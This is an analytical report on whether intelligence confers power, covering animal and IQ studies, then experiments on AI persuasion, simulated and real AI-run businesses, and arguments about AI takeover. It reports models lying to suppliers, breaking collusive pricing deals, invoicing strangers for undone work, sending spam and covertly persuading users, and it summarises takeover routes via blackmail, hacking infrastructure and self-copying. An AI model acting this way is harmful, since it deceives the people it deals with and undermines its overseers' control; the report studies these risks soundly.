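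| Causes | Find a reward from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Causes | Find a reward from the shape it causes | 83 | 68 | 64 |
| Causes | Use a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Causes | Tell a working tool from a useless one | 71 | 61 | 63 |
| Social learning | Copy a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | Understand a hint about a hidden reward | 84 | 63 | 65 |
| Communication | Gesture to obtain a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |
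| Communication | Choose a gesture that suits what the other person is attending to | 59 | 34 | 26 |
| Other minds | Follow someone's gaze | 45 | 22 | 17 |
| Other minds | Work out what someone was trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |

Toddlers and chimpanzees both averaged 68 per cent on the ten physical tests, but on the six social tests toddlers averaged 74 per cent and chimpanzees 36 per cent. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for living and exchanging knowledge in groups.

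Toddlers did clearly better than chimpanzees on four physical tests and worse on three. The stick test, which gave each participant a single try, had a large effect on the averages for the tests about causes. Without it, toddlers would have averaged 80 per cent and chimpanzees 63 per cent. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the distinctive human ability may be a grasp of hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions. On the social tests, leaving out copying reduces the toddlers' lead over chimpanzees from 38 points to 20, which is still substantial.

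Age makes the comparison harder to interpret. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the toddlers had most of their mental growth ahead of them. A toddler who matches a ten-year-old chimpanzee at physical puzzles may also have greater general intelligence. Herrmann and colleagues reply that children later pull ahead because their social skills let them learn from their culture. Their experiment cannot show which explanation is right, because all ordinary children grow up in a culture.

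The children were shyer than the apes in a separate test of temperament, which weakens the objection that human testers might have put the apes at a disadvantage. *Human Shared Intentionality and Culture* reports that an analysis of the correlations found no *g* factor, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that humans merely have "more cerebral horsepower". But skill at reading people does not bring power by itself. Dogs hold no power, although Herrmann and colleagues note that they do better than chimpanzees on social tests.

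### The Stone Age genius

Grace illustrates the importance of accumulated knowledge by imagining Alice, a Stone Age genius, and Bob, an average twenty-first-century American. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans, along with furniture and electronics. Bob's advantages came mostly from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them. Bob also benefits from better coordination, since he can use banks and instant messages while Alice has an occasional meeting of several tribes.

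Grace argues that geniuses today, by contrast, live much like everyone else. The Swedish earnings data are consistent with this, since the extra pay that goes with a higher test score is trivial compared with the difference between Alice's life and Bob's.

The example shows that a person's standard of living depends far more on the society they are born into than on their intelligence. It is less informative about power over other people. Everyone around Bob can order the same drinks, so his comforts give him no advantage over his neighbours. Alice may have been the most influential person in her tribe.

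It also leaves open whether progress depends on a few exceptional minds or on many ordinary ones. Grace leans towards the latter and cites the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the century. Grace allows that it might have taken twice as much labour without certain people, though the most likely candidates were mostly managers. So a single mind somewhat better than von Neumann's would not match the output of a whole society, but many such minds working together might.

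Even an inventor who changes society may gain little from it. Dwarkesh Patel gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. Britain had many people like Trevithick, and Patel believes they helped it build a global empire.

### Test scores and the wealth of nations

Patel takes this contrast from the economist Garett Jones, who argues that intelligence matters much more to a nation than to its individual citizens. In *National IQ and National Productivity* (2011), Jones estimates that within a country, people who score 15 IQ points higher earn about 15 per cent more. Between countries, an average score 15 points higher is associated with 150 per cent higher productivity. If both figures reflected cause and effect, most of the benefit of a person's intelligence would go to other people.

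In *Hive Mind* (2015), Jones proposes several ways this could happen. High scorers tend to save more, and some of their savings pay for machines that make other workers more productive. They cooperate more in experiments, which should help a country build honest government and efficient firms. They are also better-informed voters and more likely to support free markets, which Jones considers good for growth. Finally, people imitate their neighbours, so patience and cooperation spread.

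Jones also stresses products that a single mistake can ruin. Suppose a computer chip goes through 100 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. When workers get each step right 99 per cent of the time, 37 per cent of the chips work. When they get it right 98 per cent of the time, only 13 per cent do. A slight difference in average skill therefore almost triples the number of working chips, while one excellent worker among careless ones achieves very little.

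In one bargaining experiment that Jones describes, students haggled over the price of tin, and those with higher scores on a business school admission test got no better deals. In another, pairs of students negotiated a complicated lease for a shop in a mall, and pairs with higher average scores reached agreements worth more in total. Intelligence seems to have helped the students create value more than it helped them take it from each other. If that is true more widely, it would explain why clever countries are rich even though many clever people are not.

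The size of the national effect is much less certain. The economists Eric Hanushek and Dennis Kimko found a similar pattern in 2000 with international tests of mathematics and science. According to Jones, they thought simple comparisons between countries probably overstate the effect of test scores on growth. Prosperity also raises scores. Jones reviews evidence that malnutrition, lead and arsenic lower children's scores, and that average scores in rich countries rose two or three points a decade during the twentieth century. Poor countries would therefore have lower scores even if scores had no effect on wealth.

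Jones and the psychologist Joel Schneider tested whether average scores still predicted prosperity after controlling for region, religion, openness to trade and other factors. They did in hundreds of statistical tests, but such controls cannot show whether high scores or prosperity came first. The wages of Asian immigrants in the United States differ by only 20 to 30 per cent between countries of origin, so the country where a person works clearly matters a great deal. That fits Jones's theory, but it would also be true if good institutions made America productive for reasons unrelated to test scores. Jones attributes about half of the differences in wealth between countries to the skills that IQ tests measure, and the rest to causes such as geography, culture and colonialism.

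### The trouble with national IQ data

Jones's 2011 figures rely on a data set that the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen first published in 2002. Many of its estimates are worthless. The figure for Angola comes from 19 people, and the figure for Eritrea comes entirely from children in orphanages (Sear 2023, *The persistence of eugenics in mainstream journals highlights major gaps in research*). Somalia's comes from a single study of children in a refugee camp (*'It's rigged'*, Science Focus). For Equatorial Guinea, Lynn and Vanhanen used a school in Spain for children with disabilities and brain damage (*Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing and the culture-fairness of visuo-spatial intelligence tests*).

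Better samples would not fix the tests themselves, all of which, Sear argues, rely on cultural assumptions and put people with little schooling at a disadvantage. Researchers who tested children in Bangladesh, for instance, replaced "apple" with "mango" and "piano" with "flute", but were still reluctant to express the results as IQ points.

The errors are also biased in one direction. Sear cites a review which found that the African samples Lynn included had lower scores than those he left out. The resulting average for sub-Saharan Africa was 70, which would mean that a large share of the population had trouble living without help. Lynn, who called himself a "scientific racist", attributed the differences between regions to genes, but average scores cannot show that genes are the cause. Warne (2022), who defends part of the data set, agrees that unfamiliar test material or poor schooling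 can produce such gaps.

According to Retraction Watch's *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of ‘fundamentally flawed’ database*, by late 2025 Sear had listed 174 studies that use the data, and her complaints had led journals to retract two of them. David Becker, a colleague of Lynn's, has published updated versions of the data. Jelte Wicherts, a statistician who helped expose the original flaws, told Retraction Watch that the new versions still have many of them.

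Jones's argument does not depend entirely on Lynn, because international school tests show a similar pattern. But those tests measure what pupils have learned, so they are better evidence for the value of widespread education than for the value of *g*. A country plausibly gains more from its citizens' skills than the citizens themselves do, but the claim that it gains ten times as much rests on poor data and an unproven direction of causation.

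### Are some groups more intelligent than others?

Small groups are easier to study than nations because researchers can decide who belongs to them. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues asked whether groups have something like a *g* of their own in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010). They randomly assigned 699 people to 192 groups of two to five, which worked on puzzles, negotiations, moral decisions and brainstorming.

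Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single factor, which Woolley and colleagues called *c*, accounted for about 43 per cent of the variation in performance, much as *g* does for individuals. It also predicted how well groups did on a further task, with a correlation of 0.52 for playing checkers against a computer and 0.28 for an architectural design task.

The intelligence of a group's members had little to do with its *c*. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, a 2025 study of people working in pairs, gives the correlation between *c* and members' average intelligence as 0.15. Groups had a higher *c* if their members were good at recognising emotions from photographs of people's eyes, and if they shared the conversation evenly. Women's higher scores on the eyes test explained why groups with more women also did better. People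 who talk the most tend to become leaders, but groups in which one person does most of the talking may perform worse.

Later research casts doubt on much of this. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, pooled results from 857 groups and found an average correlation of only 0.26 between *c* and performance on other tasks (margin of error 0.10 to 0.40). Most of the studies did not control for the members' own intelligence, so they could not show that *c* helped predict performance beyond it.

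*High-performing teams* (2024) found no significant link between collective intelligence and how evenly members took turns, their scores on the eyes test or the share of women. Having conscientious members did seem to help. The study also cites meta-analyses in which team performance correlated at 0.31 with members' average intelligence and at 0.14 with their average conscientiousness. Many people get nearly full marks on the eyes test, so it cannot distinguish between them.

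Woolley and her co-workers have replicated their results several times. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* found that the eyes test predicted collective intelligence as well for groups that met online as for groups that met in person. Support from other researchers is weaker. Intelligent members seem to make a team better, to about the same modest degree that intelligence makes an individual richer or more likely to lead. The experiments do not show that groups gain much more from intelligence than individuals do.

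### Cortés and Pizarro

The Spanish conquests in the Americas show that a small group can take power without any sign of superior intelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, discussed them in a 2020 essay to ask whether a small AI system could take over a much larger world. He is not a historian and relied mainly on Wikipedia.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, had more than 200,000 inhabitants, and the empire had several million. Cortés talked his way into the city, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him until the inhabitants rebelled and drove the Spaniards out. He returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors who resented Aztec rule.

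Francisco Pizarro had only 168 soldiers when he reached the Inca empire in 1532. He invited the emperor to a meeting, ambushed his followers, took him captive and gave orders through him. Both men seized someone whom millions of people already obeyed. These cases fit Patel's argument that power comes less from brilliant scheming than from having the authority and trust to make many people work together.

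Technology helped, but Kokotajlo doubts that it was enough. He thinks 500 local warriors would not have conquered Mexico even if Cortés had given them his weapons and trained them, and suggests that the Spaniards also had better strategy and diplomacy. He attributes this to experience, because one small region is unlikely to have produced several exceptional commanders at once by chance. Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands and parts of the Caribbean, and knew what had worked.

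Kokotajlo later read a 1,400-page history from the nineteenth century and reported what he learned in *Predictions questions about conquistadors*. He concluded that horses mattered more than guns, and that a small fleet the Spaniards built on the lake around Tenochtitlán may have been essential. The book also supported his view that experience mattered. Pizarro had interviewed Cortés before setting out, whereas the Incas had never heard what happened to the Aztecs, and their emperor's men walked unarmed into the ambush. An equally intelligent ruler who knew about Cortés would probably have kept Pizarro at a distance.

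Disease is the main rival explanation for the Spanish conquests. An epidemic had killed many Incas and helped start a civil war before Pizarro arrived. In Mexico, Cortés had controlled the capital for months before smallpox broke out. The disease killed his allies as well as his enemies, but it may still have decided the final war. Kokotajlo replies that the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque had captured ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513 without help from an epidemic, usually with about a thousand soldiers and against enemies who also had cannons. But Albuquerque wanted only to hold ports, which is much easier than ruling an empire.

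Nobody can compare the intelligence of Cortés and his opponents, and Cortés may have been unusually able. Luck and local politics also mattered. One reader of Kokotajlo's follow-up pointed out that the Aztec and Inca empires were fairly new and deeply unpopular, so the Spaniards found allies easily. They had much less success against the Maya, who were divided among many small states and had no emperor to capture.

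## How do AI systems fare in contests for money, persuasion and trust?

In written conversation, the best language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) are now better than champion debaters at changing people's minds. They are much less successful in business. Several models make a healthy profit in a simulated market, but when two companies gave models real money in the second half of 2026 and left them to find customers, none made a profit. More capable models tend to do better, though there are many exceptions. The proceeds go to the people who use or own the models.

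### Debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled people in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. The table shows how many points further each group of persuaders moved opinion than the control conversation did, and the models' lead.

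| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect on opinion | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

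The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which proposals to argue for and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before their second attempt, they could practise against the model that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After allowing for chance, none of the 275 people in the first two experiments scored above the models' average of about 14 points. The best, a coached debater, scored 9.9.

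In the fourth experiment, participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the model by 21.3 pence. A choice about £1 is weak evidence that a model could talk someone into a large gift.

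Five to ten months later, the models' effect on political opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their persuaders were strangers who communicated only by text. People may be more persuasive face to face, or with someone who already knows and trusts them.

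### Speed and facts

The models' lead came largely from how much they could write. An elite debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while a model produced 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human length and speed, they were only about as persuasive as the coached debaters, who were the best-prepared people in the experiment. The lead is still relevant to intelligence, since speed is one of the abilities that human intelligence tests measure.

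Longer replies contain more factual claims. The unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed models about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well, so false claims seem to persuade people too.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, cast some doubt on this explanation. They told some models simply to persuade and others to persuade with information. The instruction to use information made Claude more persuasive but reduced GPT-5's effect from 20 percentage points to 11. Conversations with more sources and numbers changed opinions no more than others did, whereas those that urged people to take a concrete step, such as signing a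 petition, changed them most. These differences between conversations are only correlations, and a model may suggest a petition after someone has started to agree. The experiment with slowed models is better evidence of a cause, but it reduced the length of replies as well as their speed, and so reduced everything else a long reply can contain.

### Do more capable models persuade better?

Larger AI models tend to be more persuasive, but training for the task can help more than size. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Models trained with ten times as much computing power were 1.59 points more persuasive on average. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different final training, differed by 3.5 points. On that trend, a gap that large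 would require more than a hundred times as much computing power.

The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which replies would change a person's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small free model, from about 6 points to 9, which matched an earlier version of GPT-4o. Among models with the same final training, persuasiveness rose by 1.83 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, so getting the same improvement from computing power alone would take roughly 40 times as much. Giving models personal information about the people they talked to added less than half a point. The methods that increased persuasiveness most also made the models less accurate.

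Chen and colleagues compared how well four models from late 2025 persuaded people about whether to raise the American minimum wage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the share of people on its side by 16.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 14.5, Gemini 3 by 13.6 and Grok 4 by 10.7. All four were among the most capable models of their time, but Claude's effect was more than 50% larger than Grok's. General ability therefore seems to be an imperfect guide to how persuasive a model is, as it is to social skill in people.

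In an earlier experiment, Chen and colleagues also compared models with campaign videos. Models increased support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college fees by 20.3 points, while a video increased it by 13.5. The models had an advantage, because the videos lasted at most a minute and the typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words. Effects on votes for well-known candidates may be smaller. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* describes American trials in which a six-minute conversation moved support for a presidential candidate by nearly four points out of 100.

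Cheap training can make a small model about as persuasive as a large one. Many groups, including swindlers and hostile governments, could therefore use these methods to gain influence, not just the few organisations that can afford to build the largest models.

### Persuasion in everyday use

Nearly all these experiments paid people to have a conversation about politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied a chatbot that had to wait for an opportunity to persuade. They built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the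 subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them finished with one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert argument would shift the result by 1 percentage point, which is within the margin of error, and the open conversation would shift it by 21 points.

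The covert chatbot seldom had a chance to make its case. Basic income came up in only about 3.4 per cent of its conversations, and 40 per cent of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to prompt talk about the economy. When it did come up, the chatbot typically wrote 54 words about it, against 212 in the open conversation. Repetition did not seem to make the chatbot more persuasive. The third of users whose habits offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third whose habits offered the fewest, but their views changed no more.

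Timing exaggerates the contrast somewhat. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, but most users of the covert chatbot had last heard its arguments days or weeks before the final survey. Among users whose conversations gave the chatbot an opening to raise the subject within a day of that survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations. That is still less than a third of the open conversation's effect, and the effects of open conversations also fade over the following months.

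Any gain from secretly instructing a chatbot in this way would go to the company, but it would be small, and the company might lose customers. Compared with users of the ordinary chatbot, users of the covert one found it slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that a determined company could do more, such as training a model to persuade instead of only instructing it. But more forceful arguments would also be easier to notice. Participants rated the open conversation as far more of an attempt to persuade them than a neutral one.

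### A simulated vending machine

Running a business requires a wider range of skills than a 14-minute argument, and Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests them in a simulation. A model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine in San Francisco. It must find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices, restock the machine and pay a daily fee. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try to cheat, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds.

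The table gives average bank balances at the end of the year. In the arena version, several models run competing machines at the same location. The arena figures come from four games in September 2026 between GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7.

| Model | Alone | In the arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | – |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
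| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | – |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 | – |

Models have improved quickly. The Vending-Bench record has risen by about $822 a month, and Grok went from $35 to more than $10,000 within a few versions. But Andon Labs bases that trend only on models that set a record, so it leaves out those that did worse than their predecessors. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than the older Opus 5. Claude Fable 5.1 earned less than either.

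Even the best models make far less money than they could. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, four times the record. Andon Labs did not get this figure by having people play the game, so an ordinary shopkeeper might do no better than the models.

The profits are simulated, but running the models for a simulated year costs an actual $104 with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra at list prices. That money goes to OpenAI, which owns both models.

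### Bargaining and deceit

The models with the highest balances buy cheaply, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers. Competition reduces the value of this skill. GPT-6 Sol finished about $5,200 ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 when each played alone, but only about $2,400 ahead when they competed, though it still won three of the four games.

Claude Opus 5 had earned more than GPT-5.6 Sol when playing alone, but TechFeed reports that in an earlier arena contest, in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, slightly ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, made about $3,200. The models could email one another, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Breaking its promise may have helped it win, though we can't tell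 how much from one close contest.

Some models also deceive suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure available when writing the message, or if its written reasoning shows that it invented the number. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and asked its supplier for a price of $1.00, without success. It then told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the price, which was about 26% less than the model had been paying.

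A model can succeed in this market without lying, since GPT-6 Astra has the highest balance and, according to Andon Labs, never lied. Lying also doesn't guarantee success. Grok 4.7 misled suppliers and rivals and refused most refunds, yet finished last in the September arena. Deceit would probably earn less in a real market, where a supplier can ask for an invoice or warn others and the model's owner could face a lawsuit.

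### Real customers

Real businesses have been much harder for models. In Project Vend, a collaboration between Anthropic and Andon Labs, a model sold goods to real people. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that the model could research suppliers, set prices and manage stock, but lost money in the first phase through mistakes and through discounts that customers learned to exploit. Results improved in the second phase, but the project by then had new instructions and more tools and roles as well as a newer model, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from a more capable model.

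A model that can out-argue a debating champion may still be easy for customers to manipulate when it runs a shop. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recalls an AI-run vending machine that went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters talked it into giving away all its stock. The article also relays a reporter's account of visiting an AI-run shop in San Francisco, which had no customers and was losing money fast.

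In late 2026, Andon Labs let three leading models invent their own businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the rules. Each model started five businesses, with $1,000 for each, a bank account, a website and no human help. The models were not allowed to contact strangers to sell to them, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to offer something customers could not get by asking a chatbot. Their ideas included same-day funeral programmes and next-day translation. The table shows each business's results on Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

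| Model | Total sales | Average loss per business | Range of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 to $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 to $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 to $311 |

GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first because it spent the least. 新智元, a Chinese technology outlet, reports in *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) that the model concluded doing nothing would be most profitable. Andon Labs thought this conclusion owed more to pessimism than to data, but doing nothing would have won this contest. Claude Fable 5.2 showed more commercial ability, with $698 in sales, but lost more money.

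The contest is a harsh test, because few new companies make a profit in their first 77 hours, and no people took part for comparison. It does show that these models could not quickly turn general ability into income. A similar experiment, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), had an even worse outcome. Seven models each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible, and they earned nothing in 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 invoiced strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done, and Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers and sent them spam, and Muse was inactive for more than 40 hours in a row.

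The developers and hosts of the models came out ahead. The seven agents spent about $2,800 on running the models and $360 on everything else. Andon Labs lost about $2,700 of the $15,000 it put into its 15 businesses, not counting any cost of running the models.

Persuasion experiments and real businesses differ most in how the model finds an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to read and reply, whereas a new business has to attract people who have no reason to notice it. The covert chatbot had the same problem on a smaller scale, because it had users but could rarely raise its subject. Sending more messages is not enough, since the seven models in the Bottleneck Labs experiment sent 2,797 spam emails and earned nothing.

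### Are models liked and trusted?

People who talked to a model about donating rated it as more empathetic and enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, who had typically had about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The model was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve rather than to be charming. The length and speed of its replies may also have helped. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the models down in the political experiments, participants found them more human but felt less well understood and enjoyed the conversation less.

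These ratings measure how people felt after a few minutes, and someone who has just changed their mind may rate the partner highly on everything, so the ratings do not show that models understand emotions better than canvassers do. Trust grew only slightly over a longer period. Participants were paid to use a chatbot built by Velez and colleagues, and their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale in the month before the covert persuasion began.

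People may trust models when they should not. Participants in the debating experiments could hardly tell when a partner gave them false information. The share of inaccurate claims correlated at only 0.05 with their feeling that the partner had lied or made things up, and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Labeling messages as coming from an AI does not seem to protect people either. An earlier study cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that such labels did not make messages less persuasive.

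Whoever writes the model's instructions benefits first from this trust. In the donation experiment, researchers wrote the instructions and the charity received the money. Small charities and campaigns could gain a lot from cheap persuasion, because they cannot afford many professional canvassers. But wealthy organisations can pay for more conversations and may get the best models first.

Developers have a further advantage that equal access would not remove. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers can decide which positions their models will argue for. If both sides in a referendum used the same model and it argued better for one of them, the developer would have influenced the result.

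## Does the human evidence show whether a superhuman AI would gain control?

The human evidence cannot settle whether a superhuman AI would gain control. The most intelligent people seldom end up in charge, which counts against the idea that a system somewhat more intelligent than people would do so automatically. But nobody has been as far ahead of other people in intelligence as a superhuman AI might be, and people cannot copy themselves. An AI would, however, start without the money, rights and relationships that most adults have.

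### The argument in steps

The argument that an AI could gain control has three steps.

1. Intelligence brings power.
2. An AI could become far more intelligent than any human.
3. Such an AI could therefore gain control over humanity if it sought to.

Whether it would seek control depends on its goals, and human test scores and careers provide no evidence about those.

People who make the argument often support the first step by comparing humans with other animals. Brock's *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (2026) recalls a 2015 radio interview in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom said that humans owe their power over other animals to intelligence, and that machines more intelligent than humans could be very powerful relative to us. His example was the gorilla, whose fate depends on what humans do. Brock objects that the comparison gives listeners a picture of helplessness without explaining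 which abilities would put people in the gorilla's position, or how those abilities would become power over people who resist.

*Automatic Authorities* (2024) distinguishes "power to", the ability to do things, from "power over", a relation between people. Alice has power over Bob if she can get him to do things he wouldn't otherwise do. A high income mostly gives someone power to do things, such as buy a house, whereas a minister or chief executive has power over others. The control argument is about power over people, so the evidence on office and leadership bears on it more directly than the evidence on income.

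Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Matthan (2025), in *Humans risk becoming tools in the hands of AI systems*, they divide intelligence into predicting the world and steering it, where steering means carrying out the actions that lead to a chosen outcome. This makes the first step of the argument partly true by definition, because a system that can steer the world already has power.

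The second step may ask for more than the argument needs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the problem as a gap between two quantities:

G(t) = C_AI(t) - C_control(t)

C_AI is the ability of AI systems to do things with serious consequences, and C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to monitor, limit and interrupt those systems. The gap between the two widens whenever C_AI grows faster than C_control. Neither has a unit of measurement, and a widening gap does not prove that control has failed. But people could lose control to AI systems that don't surpass them at everything, if there are enough of those systems or they make important enough decisions.

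Grace describes a fast and a slow route to control. On the fast route, an AI invents technology or strategies that overwhelm everyone else, perhaps after repeatedly improving itself. On the slow route, AI systems gradually gain money and positions because they are better than people at getting them. The evidence on human careers bears mainly on the slow route, because the Swedish registers include no examples of people using a new weapon to overpower the government.

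### The case for the argument

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* lists six abilities that could help an AI gain power. Barak and Edelman, the computer scientists who argued from Swedish test scores that intelligence is not the key to leadership, consider each one and doubt that any would put an AI in charge.

| Ability | How it could bring power | Barak and Edelman's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Access to computers, money and secrets | Engineers do this work, not leaders |
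| Technology research | Tools or weapons that others lack | Scientists do this work, not leaders |
| Economic productivity | Income | Employees can do this without leading |
| Improving AI systems | More of every other ability | Computing hardware may set hard limits |
| Social manipulation | Human helpers | Cleverness helps little in getting a toy from a child |
| Long-term strategy | Success against determined opponents | The world is too unpredictable for elaborate plans |

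Their first three replies are weak. Engineers seldom run countries, but most engineers also obey the law and work for someone else. A hacker who could break into any bank would have a great deal of power without being appointed to anything. The studies of conscripts and candidates measure power that people gained through jobs and elections, so they don't show how much someone could gain by hacking.

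The reply about manipulation is weaker now that language models have out-argued champion debaters. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before general intelligence. He seems to have been right about short written conversations. The paper also reports a much stronger claim, that just letting an AI send emails or write tweets would give it vast power over the world. The models that sent thousands of spam emails and earned nothing are evidence against that claim, but only for current models.

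According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to begin affecting the physical world by persuading, paying or blackmailing people to act for it. It could then hack the systems that run power stations and other infrastructure, and eventually control its own robots. They point to @Truth_Terminal, a language model on X that asked its audience for money to hire a server and came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. This shows that a program can attract a fortune, but the case may owe more to a fascinated audience and luck than to intelligence. There's no sign that the model was unusually intelligent, and other models have failed to find a single customer.

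They don't think the AI would need to be vastly superhuman. In a story in the book, a system about as able as a moderately gifted genius defeats humanity because it has other advantages. It can copy itself almost instantly, while a human adult takes about 20 years to raise, and the copies work around the clock towards the same goal. *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both men work, calls human extinction the default outcome unless governments halt AI development. That forecast also depends on their belief that such systems would have goals that conflict with ours.

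Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they cannot predict how an AI would win, but compare it to Stockfish, a chess program. Nobody can say which moves Stockfish will make, yet everyone knows that it will beat any human. The comparison shows how much better ability pays in chess than in a career. Chess players have Elo ratings, and under the standard formula a player rated d points below an opponent can expect to score

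1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

points per game. Grace puts the difference between the best and worst human players at about 2,000 points, so the worst could expect about one point in 100,000 games. By contrast, a man with an IQ of 145 is about 20 times as likely as a man of average intelligence to reach the top 0.1 per cent for income, and will still probably never get there.

Skill matters so much in chess partly because both players start with the same pieces, follow fixed rules and see the whole board. A much better player can still lose if they start without a queen. Whether the most intelligent side would gain control of the world depends on the resources it starts with and on whether the others can change the rules.

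### Money, allies and trust

Grace argues that intelligence is only one of the things that help someone gain power. Others include money, social standing, allies, a reputation for honesty and freedom from discrimination, and an AI might have little of any of these. She knows of no reason to assume that an advantage in intelligence would eventually outweigh disadvantages in everything else.

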